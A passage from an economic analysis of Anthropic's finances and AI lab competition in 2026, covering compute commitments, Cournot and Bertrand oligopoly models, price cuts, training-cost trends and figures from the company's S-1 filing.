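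The $900.9 billion total is about eleven times Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, but Anthropic will pay it over almost two decades. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion is due in the first year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, which gives the following averages.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
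| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic's revenue in the first year would be about $68 billion, nearly enough to cover the $70.7 billion. After its other costs, at their 2026 rate, it would lose more than $20 billion, far less than the $81.3 billion it raised from the public. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue would reach about $82 billion over the same four quarters if growth slowed sharply and $194 billion if it continued at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic could therefore survive a very bad year, which fits Amodei's description of planning around the 10th percentile.

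The bill could be higher, because the $70.7 billion appears to include SpaceX only until the earliest exit dates. Keeping SpaceX for the whole year would add perhaps $15 billion, but Anthropic could decide whether to do that after seeing its sales.

Anthropic's earlier orders also look cautious. At Amodei's prices, the 1.43 gigawatts in the five data centers would cost $14 billion to $21 billion a year, roughly twice Anthropic's run rate when it announced the plan in November 2025. By comparison, the lab in his bankruptcy example ordered compute costing a hundred times its current revenue. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion by May 2026, and the company then had to look for more compute at short notice, but Amodei had said he was prepared to make the error of buying too little.

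The years after September 2027 are riskier. Anthropic will need revenue about 45% above October's run rate just to pay for compute, at an average of $117 billion a year, and any new contracts would raise the revenue it needs. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a one-year delay would probably not ruin it. A lasting fall in revenue could, even without a collapse in demand for AI, because customers can move to a rival while Anthropic still has to pay for the compute it reserved for them.

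## Competition among a few firms

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers, so whether it can pay its bills depends partly on how hard the labs compete. Amodei expects them to keep healthy margins. He asked Patel to imagine a textbook market with a few firms, each with a high gross margin because models are cheap to run. If three firms act independently and rationally, he said, the margin "doesn't equilibrate to zero". He called this the Cournot equilibrium, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838.

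Amodei expects "three, maybe four" firms because a frontier lab needs enormous amounts of capital and skill. He compares this to the cloud market, where he also counts three or four large companies that make reasonable profits. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should soften competition further. He does not expect a monopoly like Facebook's, which grew because people join a social network to reach those already on it.

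### What Cournot's model implies

In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total quantity, *Q*. Let the price be *a* − *Q*, where *a* is the most any customer would pay. Each unit costs *c* to supply, so a firm that sells *q* units makes a profit of *q*(*a* − *Q* − *c*).

Selling one more unit brings in its margin, *a* − *Q* − *c*, but also lowers the price slightly on the *q* units the firm already sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal, at *q* = *a* − *Q* − *c*. With *n* identical firms, *Q* is *nq*, which gives:

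- Each firm sells (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1).
- The price is (*a* + *nc*)/(*n* + 1).

The table uses *a* = 100 and *c* = 20.

| Number of firms | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 67% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 47 | 57% | 711 |
| 3 | 40 | 50% | 400 |
| 4 | 36 | 44% | 256 |
| 10 | 27 | 27% | 53 |

Three firms sell 20 units each at a price of 40. If one of them sold 21, the price would fall to 39 and its profit would fall from 400 to 399. The firms therefore keep their margin without any agreement between them.

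The margin depends on *a* and *c* as well as the number of firms. For three firms to reach the 67% margin in Amodei's compute example, *a* must be nine times *c*. His remark that inference is efficient therefore matters as much as his count of competitors.

### Price competition and capacity

In an 1883 review of Cournot's work, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected that firms would compete by undercutting each other's prices. Suppose two labs sell identical models and each has enough compute for every customer. If one charges 40, the other can charge 39 and take the whole market. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 20, the cost of supply, so under these assumptions two firms are enough to eliminate the margin.

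David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983) that firms competing on price can still arrive at the Cournot quantities and price if they build capacity first. A firm that has built enough for only 20 units gains nothing by lowering its price to 39, because it cannot serve the extra customers. The result depends on their assumptions about demand and about which customers get the cheaper supply.

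This fits AI labs fairly well, because they publish prices but order most of their compute a year or two ahead. Compute was also scarce in 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers were taking the capacity almost as fast (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Wallstreetcn).

But a lab's capacity is less rigid than a factory's. A lab that uses half its chips for research could use those chips to serve customers instead and double its sales, but it would do so only if the extra sales were worth more than the research. A more efficient model also lets a lab serve more customers with the same chips.

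The protection disappears if the labs build too much. Suppose each of the three firms has paid for enough compute to sell 20 units, and *a* turns out to be 80 instead of 100. If running the chips costs almost nothing extra, each firm does best by selling all it can, and the price falls to 20. That price only covers the cost of the compute, so a 20% drop in what customers will pay eliminates a 50% margin.

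Amodei's forecasting example leaves this out because he changed how much compute customers wanted but kept revenue per unit the same. If all the labs overestimated demand at once, they would have both idle chips and lower prices, and they would start losing money sooner than his numbers imply.

Suppliers can also take part of the margin by raising their prices. In the example, doubling the cost *c* to 40 raises the price to 55 and cuts each firm's gross profit from 400 to 225. Dwarkesh Patel asked the analyst Dylan Patel why the price of compute would not rise until it matched what labs could earn from it. Dylan Patel expected chip and memory makers to raise their prices, but thought most compute would still sell for less than $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders need a customer's commitment before they can borrow, so they cannot wait for the highest bidder.

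### The cloud market as precedent

Margins in the cloud market are very high, though Amodei described them as "not astronomical, but they're not zero." The figures below are for July to September 2026. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) figures come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), and the Google figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

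| Business | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $45.98 billion | 39% | $17.77 billion | 39% |
| Google Cloud | $30.71 billion | 103% | $11.12 billion | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | not published | not published |

The same reports imply margins of about 35% for AWS and 24% for Google Cloud a year earlier. Microsoft reports Azure as part of a larger division, which earned $40.56 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion (杨 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), a margin of 53%. But Azure provides less than half of that revenue, and the division also includes Microsoft's profitable office software.

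These are operating margins, which are calculated after subtracting research and salary costs, so the precedent supports a stronger claim than Amodei's, which was about gross margins. Three large companies can evidently sell similar services and make large profits.

It is less clear that AI labs can do the same. The labs are among the cloud companies' biggest customers, so some of the profit in the table comes from what they spend on compute. The figures also come from a year of shortage, and operating income spreads the cost of a data center over many years. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was −$42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, mainly because of spending on AI.

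Cloud companies' margins may not carry over to AI labs, even though labs' products differ more than cloud services, which Amodei called "very undifferentiated". A business that keeps its data with one cloud company and builds its software around that company's tools will find it expensive to move. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* notes that AWS has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached an operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025. Dubach attributed this to the cost of leaving and to AWS's control of much of its own technology, and doubted that labs could build anything similar. Unlike cloud companies, labs also have to replace their main product every few months with one that costs far more to develop.

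### Entry costs and the number of firms

To show how hard entry is, Amodei imagined offering someone $100 billion to disrupt the industry. The newcomer would be betting the money that it could do everything the existing firms had learned to do. Patel added, "Only to decrease the profit," and Amodei agreed that margins would fall once the newcomer arrived.

In the example, a fourth firm would earn a gross profit of 256 a year, so it would stay out if research and other fixed costs were higher than that. The three existing firms earn 400 each and can stay in business only if those costs are below 400. The market therefore holds exactly three firms when each firm's fixed costs are between 256 and 400 a year, which leaves each with a profit of at most 144. The existing firms also have to pay the high costs that keep newcomers out. They do better if much of the cost is a one-off, such as learning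 to run a giant data center, but the cost of training new models recurs every year.

A growing market makes entry more attractive. If the number of customers quadruples while fixed costs stay at 300 per firm, the market has room for eight firms instead of three. Amodei expects the market to grow much more than fourfold.

According to 鲍, Jassy predicted that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two to three years, and that most companies would use several, sometimes in the same application. In the original example, six firms would have a gross margin of 36% and eight would have 31%, and each firm's gross profit would fall from 400 to between 79 and 131. Jassy has a commercial interest in this outcome because Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to many labs' models. In 2026, Bedrock added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai.

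Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have more than five gigawatts of compute each by the end of 2026, and to take about half of the world's new compute by the end of 2027. They can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip, which makes it harder for a newcomer to get chips. But he also said that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, had only 100 to 200 megawatts each and were not far behind. At $12.5 million a megawatt, that costs at most $2.5 billion a year, compared with more than $60 billion for either American lab. Amodei's $100 billion may be a fair estimate of what it costs to be at the frontier, but a company can get fairly close for much less.

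### Research can use up the margin

Cournot's result concerns profit before research spending. If a research race costs each of the three firms 400 a year, the same amount each spends on serving customers, they keep their 50% gross margin but make no profit. The lab in Amodei's compute example also breaks even when it has a 50% gross margin and splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers.

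Patel put this problem more simply. "Right now we do have three leading firms and they're not making profit," he told Amodei, and asked what would change. Amodei replied with his example of a company that loses money even though its models make money. The example is consistent, but it means that having only three firms was not enough to make them profitable. Whether they become profitable then depends on research spending, and Amodei had just said that companies "will compete to push their research budgets up."

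The economist John Sutton studied industries like this in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), mainly using evidence from food and drink companies. Technology roughly fixes some costs, such as building a factory of workable size. Companies choose how much to spend on others, such as advertising and research, to make customers want the product more. Sutton called this second kind endogenous sunk costs. When they matter a great deal, a larger market does not necessarily attract more firms, because the leading companies spend more as the market grows and a newcomer has to match them.

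In the example, if fixed costs rise from 300 to 1,200 as the market quadruples, there is still room for only three firms. Sutton's work is therefore a better reason for Amodei to expect few labs than today's cost of entry. But the number stays small because research spending keeps rising, and that spending reduces the profit Amodei expects the labs to keep.

How much profit would remain depends on how strongly customers respond to research. Suppose three labs divide a combined gross profit of 1,200 in proportion to their research spending. Each lab raises its research budget until another dollar brings in only a dollar of gross profit, which happens when each spends 267. Each then keeps 133 of its 400 share. If all the research money goes on compute, training takes 40% of a lab's compute, which is less than its 50% gross margin, as Amodei predicted.

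In that case, a lab that spends twice as much as a rival earns twice as much gross profit. If it earned 2.8 times as much, each lab would spend 400 and keep nothing. This could happen even with logarithmic returns, because a slight improvement can move a lot of business if customers can easily switch to the best model.

### Switching and copying

Programmers can easily switch between models. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, wrote that a developer can try another model on the same code by changing a setting in a coding tool. He could hardly tell new models apart except by subjective impressions, and concluded that the labs have little protection from competition. Dubach noted that almost every provider accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer may need to change only two lines of code. Models that a lab has customized for one client are harder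 to replace, but few customers use them.

Large companies probably switch labs more slowly. Amodei said that legal and security reviews delay the adoption of AI, and they should also delay a move from one lab to another. But a company that buys models through Bedrock already has a contract with Amazon, so it can try a rival lab's model without starting from scratch.

Customers can also choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In early 2026, Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for a model in its Qwen 3.5 family, compared with $3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Alibaba's own tests, a small model from that family matched Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks, about five months after Sonnet's release. A company's tests of its own products are weak evidence, but open models can affect prices without matching the newest closed ones, because many tasks don't need the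 best model.

Dubach compared open models to the small steel mills of the 1960s, which began with the cheapest product, reinforcing bars, and then took over the markets for increasingly profitable ones. The large steelmakers gave up the cheap end of the market because it earned them little, and eventually ran out of more profitable products to move to.

Rivals can also learn from a lab's model directly, through distillation. They send it many questions and train their own model on its answers. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5.1 model, so ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $1 million. The rival still has to pay for its own training, and labs forbid distillation and try to block accounts that appear to be doing it. But distillation lets a follower acquire some of the results of research that cost the leader billions.

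### The price cuts of 2026

From July to September, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices repeatedly. Woolf listed the main changes, given here in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Date | Model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20, for three months |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
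| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Google joined in by releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic canceled a planned increase for Sonnet 5, as 央视财经's *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026) reported. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, said the price war was driving down the labs' ability to profit from AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

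Both labs said they were passing on savings from running their models more efficiently. In Cournot's model, lower costs reduce prices but raise margins, so a price cut doesn't prove that margins are shrinking. If *c* falls from 20 to 10 with three firms, the price falls from 40 to 32.5 and the gross margin rises from 50% to 69%.

Efficiency alone probably doesn't explain the largest price cuts. In the example, the price would fall by only 37.5% even if *c* fell to zero, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Customers must also have become less willing to pay for Luna, probably because they had a cheap alternative. OpenAI's own chart showed that, without the cut, Luna would have offered worse value than DeepSeek's open V4 Pro.

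The best models kept their headline prices for a while, but other models soon offered the same quality for less. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable, at $2 and $10. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, which it had launched three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price.

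Anthropic also cut its price for rereading earlier parts of a conversation, which coding tools do constantly. Woolf calculated that this made Fable 5.1 cheaper to use than Fable 5 by 70% to 75%, assuming that rereading accounts for nearly all of a coding tool's cost. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. If that saving comes entirely from lower prices, it suggests that rereading accounts for only about half of the cost, which would make Fable 5.1 about 38% cheaper than Fable 5.

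The price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That is small relative to its revenue of $17 billion, but slightly more than its operating loss of $567 million. With the same sales and costs but no price cuts, Anthropic would roughly have broken even. This comparison probably overstates the damage, since lower prices attract more use. Anthropic also blamed the loss on expensive short-term compute and $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations, as Nolan reported. However, Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, so most of the effect of its lower price will appear in the fourth.

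Customers did respond to lower prices. Woolf cited data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, showing that the average cost of a token had fallen to 43% of its April level by October while total spending rose. Vercel's customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Better models also contributed to this increase, and the figures do not separate their effect from that of lower prices.

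### Airlines

Critics often compare AI labs to airlines, which make little money. Dubach quoted David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who wrote that businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs "almost always see prices competed down to marginal cost, like airlines." Airlines earned an average net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000. More recently, their trade association projected a return on investment of 6.8%, below their 8.2% cost of capital.

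Cahn was writing about renting out chips by the hour, and he made an exception for monopolies and oligopolies. Amodei argues that the labs are an oligopoly, so Cahn's statement contradicts him less directly than it seems to.

Airlines are harder for his account to explain. Many routes have only a few competitors, and airlines order planes years in advance, much as the firms in Kreps and Scheinkman's model build capacity before setting prices. Yet airlines' profits are poor, partly because an empty seat is worth nothing after takeoff and costs very little to fill, so an airline with spare seats has a strong reason to cut fares. Unused time on a chip is lost in the same way, but a lab can use spare chips for research, so it has less reason than an airline to cut prices.

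### How much the models still differ

Price competition is milder when customers prefer different sellers. In economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, two firms sell to customers whose tastes are spread evenly between them. Each firm charges its cost plus what its most loyal customer would lose by switching. If the cost and that loss are both 20, both firms charge 40, the same price as three Cournot firms.

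Amodei said that Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different types of coding. Jassy's prediction that companies will use several models together fits this view, since a company would have little reason to combine interchangeable models. But a company that uses several models can also move work between them whenever one gets cheaper.

A lead in quality doesn't last as long as a difference in style. If Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic's models caused its slow third quarter, customers leave when quality slips.

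Revenue per megawatt is the best available measure of what customers will pay for the leading models. Dylan Patel said that anyone could rent chips, download the weights of Moonshot's open Kimi model, and earn more than the compute costs. By his estimates, the leading labs earned roughly two to four times that cost even though cheap open models were available, which is strong evidence against Bertrand's outcome in mid-2026. He made these estimates before the September price cuts. He also warned that revenue per megawatt could stall or fall if the labs held back their best models, because other models would become competitive again.

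## What happens when training costs stop rising

High revenue per megawatt doesn't make a lab profitable if each model costs several times as much as the last. Amodei's final argument was that costs have to stop multiplying like this. He told Patel that labs lose money because they are still in the "exponential scale-up phase of compute". In the equilibrium he expects, the country of geniuses exists and a lab spends about as much on its next model as on its current one. Training costs might still be rising by then, he said, but more slowly.

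### The ceiling on compute

"At some point you run out of money in the economy," Amodei said. Patel objected that the economy would grow too. Amodei agreed, and thought AI might raise growth to 10% or 20% a year. But compute is tripling every year, so it would still outgrow the economy.

The 10 to 15 gigawatts that the industry was building in 2026 cost about $150 billion a year at the middle of Amodei's price range. Tripling that four times gives about $12 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes $1 trillion as almost 1% of gross world product, so world output is somewhat above $100 trillion. The table uses an assumed output of $120 trillion for 2026, so $12 trillion is a tenth of today's output.

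| Year | Yearly cost of compute | Share of world output at 10% growth | Share at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $150 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2028 | $1.35 trillion | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2030 | $12 trillion | 7% | 5% |
| 2032 | $109 trillion | 51% | 31% |
| 2033 | $328 trillion | 140% | 76% |

With 10% economic growth, the tripling becomes impossible in 2033. Doubling the growth rate to 20% delays that only until 2034. Amodei is right that the scale-up must end, and it would probably slow well before compute took half of everything the world produces.

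Individual labs may have to slow down sooner. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If the two labs started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

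### Whether training costs are still rising

Training costs are still rising, though probably more slowly than in Amodei's examples, where each model costs ten times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 a year. That is a long-run trend, so it is weak evidence about the past year.

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date over time, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, about doubling each year. If the cost had grown by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would have risen about 60-fold. The chart may miss some expensive runs, because labs have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

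Amodei once expected much higher training costs. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), he said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that the figure was heading for $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In Poleg's chart, the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections, partly from a consultancy, of $1 billion to $3 billion per model in late 2027.

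These figures cover individual models, mostly just their final training runs, while Amodei counts all research as training. Labs' research budgets have grown faster than the cost of their largest known runs. OpenAI's research budget rose about 2.5-fold in 2025. If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, it was spending about $12 billion a year on research, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Total compute spending also rose. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

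The supply of chips limits how long training compute can keep growing at its recent pace. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is possible only while labs take a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer. Labs also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

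Power is another constraint. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI lists large power connections and permits among the scarce things a developer has to secure. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that power, capital and data are replacing chips as the main limits. But the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, so compute was still scarce.

Money seems to be a less urgent limit for now, since investors have lent large sums to Anthropic's projects. It could become the main limit within a few years, because the big cloud companies already put most of their operating profit into capital spending.

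How a slowdown in training spending affects profits depends on its cause. A shortage of chips or power holds back every lab and helps keep prices up. If money runs short instead, the weakest labs suffer first, and a lab that has to stop while its rivals continue will lose its customers.

### Profit as the scale-up slows

The formula for a lab's yearly profit or loss is *T*(*mg* − *k*), where *k* is the cost of the next model relative to the last. When growth in training costs slows, *k* falls towards 1. The table starts with Amodei's $1 billion model and shows the yearly profit or loss as *k* falls over five years, for three values of *mg*, the gross profit per dollar spent on training. Amodei's example has an *mg* of 3. OpenAI's *mg* in 2025 was about 1.2 counting only computing costs, and 0.7 counting all research.

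| Year | *k* | Cost of next model | Result if *mg* = 3 | Result if *mg* = 1.2 | Result if *mg* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $10 billion | −$7 billion | −$9 billion | −$9 billion |
| 2 | 5 | $50 billion | −$20 billion | −$38 billion | −$43 billion |
| 3 | 3 | $150 billion | 0 | −$90 billion | −$115 billion |
| 4 | 2 | $300 billion | $150 billion | −$120 billion | −$195 billion |
| 5 | 1 | $300 billion | $600 billion | $60 billion | −$90 billion |

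Amodei's lab breaks even while its training costs are still tripling, so his account doesn't require those costs to stop rising altogether. The lab with an *mg* of 1.2 loses about $257 billion before its first profit, and would then need more than four years of $60 billion annual profits to earn that back. The third lab never makes a profit.

The table also assumes that *mg* stays the same as *k* falls, which is doubtful. Customers pay for a new model partly because it is much better than the old one, and each new model may be a smaller improvement once labs stop multiplying their spending. The next table returns to the $1 billion model, which brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, and assumes that the next model also costs $1 billion to train.

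| What else changes | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion |
| The lab needs a new model only every two years | $2.5 billion |
| The cost of serving customers falls 43% | $2.4 billion |
| A rival takes half the customers | $0.5 billion |
| Prices fall by half | 0 |
| Prices fall by 60% | −$0.4 billion |

The 43% comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, which measured capacity for agentic work, where a model carries out a long task. Compute grew only 2.6-fold that year, so each unit could do about 77% more work. But the cost of serving could also rise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running frontier-level models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even though token prices generally fell. This happened because the newest models can need far more computing to do slightly better. If labs replaced larger training runs with longer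 reasoning, they would spend less on research but more on each answer.

Price cuts reduce profit more than any other change in the table. OpenAI halved the price of its Sol model in September 2026, so a fall of 50% is realistic. If customers responded by doubling their usage, the lab would keep $1 billion of its profit.

Research could also become cheaper if AI did more of it, but labs might then choose to do more research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where labor includes work by both people and AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so more labor makes compute more useful. In this model, doubling labor raises the value of an extra unit of compute by about 46%, and a lab would have to double its compute to bring that value back to its old level.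 Using AI for research could therefore increase the amount a lab spends on compute.

### Whether the frontier has to keep moving

Patel asked Amodei to suppose that compute had reached its cap. Patel argued that a lab can charge a high margin only if its model is better than the alternatives, so it would have to keep making algorithmic progress "forever and ever". On this view, Amodei's equilibrium could never be a steady state.

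Amodei replied, "I don't think that's true," and returned to his argument that a few firms can keep their margins. That argument answers part of the objection, because it means a lab doesn't have to be ahead of its two main rivals to keep its margins.

However, all three have to stay ahead of companies that could enter the market, and high entry costs protect them only while the frontier is moving. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, developers in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that had originally cost several times as much. If costs fell tenfold every three years, a newcomer could match a $10 billion model for $1 billion after three years and $100 million after six. The newcomer would still need chips to serve customers, but it could rent them.

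*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that this has already happened. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million and matched or exceeded the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. The paper calls this a "structural refutation" of the idea that high costs protect the leading labs. That is an overstatement, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously after R1 appeared. But by then they were selling better models than o1, which fits Patel's argument.

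Amodei expects labs in this equilibrium to keep improving their algorithms while spending roughly the same amount on each model. Better chips would also help, because their performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Patel is right that models have to keep getting better, but a lab could improve them without raising its budget every year.

Progress would probably be slower, though. If returns to compute are logarithmic, increasing compute by 49% a year would improve models about a quarter as much as the fivefold annual increases of recent years. A rival eight months behind would then be as close in quality as a rival two months behind is now, unless better algorithms made up the difference. Customers would have less reason to pay extra for the leading model.

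Amodei's reply shows that a few equally good labs can make a profit, but not that there will still be only a few once progress slows. To show that, he would need to identify barriers to entry that don't depend on having the best model, such as scarce compute or the switching costs that protect cloud companies.

### If AI can build AI

Amodei raised one exception to his argument. If AI models can produce new models themselves, that ability could spread until anyone can build anything and "there's no moat around anything at all". He thought this would turn the whole economy, not just AI, into a commodity business, and wondered whether that might even be desirable. If it happened, he thought it would come long after the country of geniuses.

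Patel replied that AI research would be among the first things to spread, because it depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would be abundant. He added that algorithmic ideas already spread unusually fast. Amodei answered that some parts of AI research are moving more slowly than coding, and that once models build their successors, the whole economy will move at roughly the same pace.

Patel's order of events seems more likely. Amodei expects medicine to take longer, while anyone with the code and enough chips can use a new training method immediately. A lab's expertise could therefore lose its value years before a drug company's factories do. Chips and power would still be scarce, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so much of the profit could go to their suppliers.

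The exception may also arrive sooner than Amodei suggested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported that in November Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1 that it might soon reach the dramatic AI-driven acceleration defined in its safety policy. Anthropic based this on internal estimates and its expectations for the next generation of models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

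At first, such a model would probably increase the profits of the lab that built it. The threat Amodei described begins when other companies can build one too. Mowshowitz read the original S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. His paraphrase is compatible with Amodei's exception. A lab that cannot automate its research falls behind those that can, but if every lab succeeds, none gains a lasting advantage. If Mowshowitz and Amodei are both right, Anthropic would have to pursue a technology that could eventually destroy its margins.

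Anthropic also told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight. If that oversight slows its research, a less careful rival could overtake it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Amodei has called for labs to coordinate on the pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. An agreement covering every frontier lab could bring *k* down without any of them losing customers to a rival that kept going, although labs outside the agreement would have more time to catch up.

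## What the accounts of 2025 and 2026 show

Training costs are still rising, so nobody can yet observe the equilibrium Amodei described, but his claims about the years before it are easier to test. The S-1 that Anthropic published in October 2026 and the amendment it filed on 2 November cover seven quarters, although Rijo notes that the latest interim figures are unaudited.

### Results by quarter

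Anthropic reports what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all its spending on compute and infrastructure, including training. At a compute efficiency of 1, revenue covers this spending but leaves nothing for salaries or other costs. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute efficiency | Other costs | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
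| January to March 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 | – | loss |
| April to June 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 | – | loss |
| July to September 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 | – | loss |
| October to December 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67–0.69 | – | loss |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 3.01 | −1.67 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 7.66 | −0.57 |

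Most of the revenue and compute figures come from Sacra. Parekh (2026) calculated in *AI*, a newsletter article about the filing, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Several other entries were calculated by subtraction. For example, compute cost $18.81 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $9.86 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $8.95 billion for the first half. The entry for late 2025 is approximate because Tully gives both 67 cents of revenue per dollar of compute and a ratio of 0.69.

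Between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 31-fold and its spending on compute about sixfold. According to the accounts, it spent about $7.4 billion on compute in 2025. Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion from press reports, so outsiders had a fairly good idea of Anthropic's costs before it published them.

Other costs came to $8 billion in the first half of 2026. If more than two-thirds of compute went to research, at most $3.8 billion of this went on research costs besides compute, such as researchers' pay, and at least $4.2 billion went on selling Claude and running the company. Anthropic counts the cloud companies' share of sales as a marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Lorica found that 48% of first-half revenue came through those companies. If they kept 20% of that revenue, which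 is only an assumption, their share would be about $1.6 billion.

### Why the net losses are so large

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $104 billion over nine months, more than three times its revenue. Its operating loss over the nine months was $1.26 billion. Almost all of the difference came from convertible notes. According to Sacra, changes in the value of notes and similar instruments added $94.3 billion to the net loss. Parekh found a further $8.8 billion loss in the first half from agreements to sell such notes.

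Anthropic's net result gets worse when its valuation rises, because of notes that lenders can exchange for shares. Suppose one such note could be exchanged for shares worth $1 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. In May, investors valued the company at $900 billion before adding $65 billion of new money. The same shares would then be worth about $2.4 billion, and Anthropic would record a loss of about $1.4 billion without paying anyone. If its valuation had fallen instead, it would have recorded a gain.

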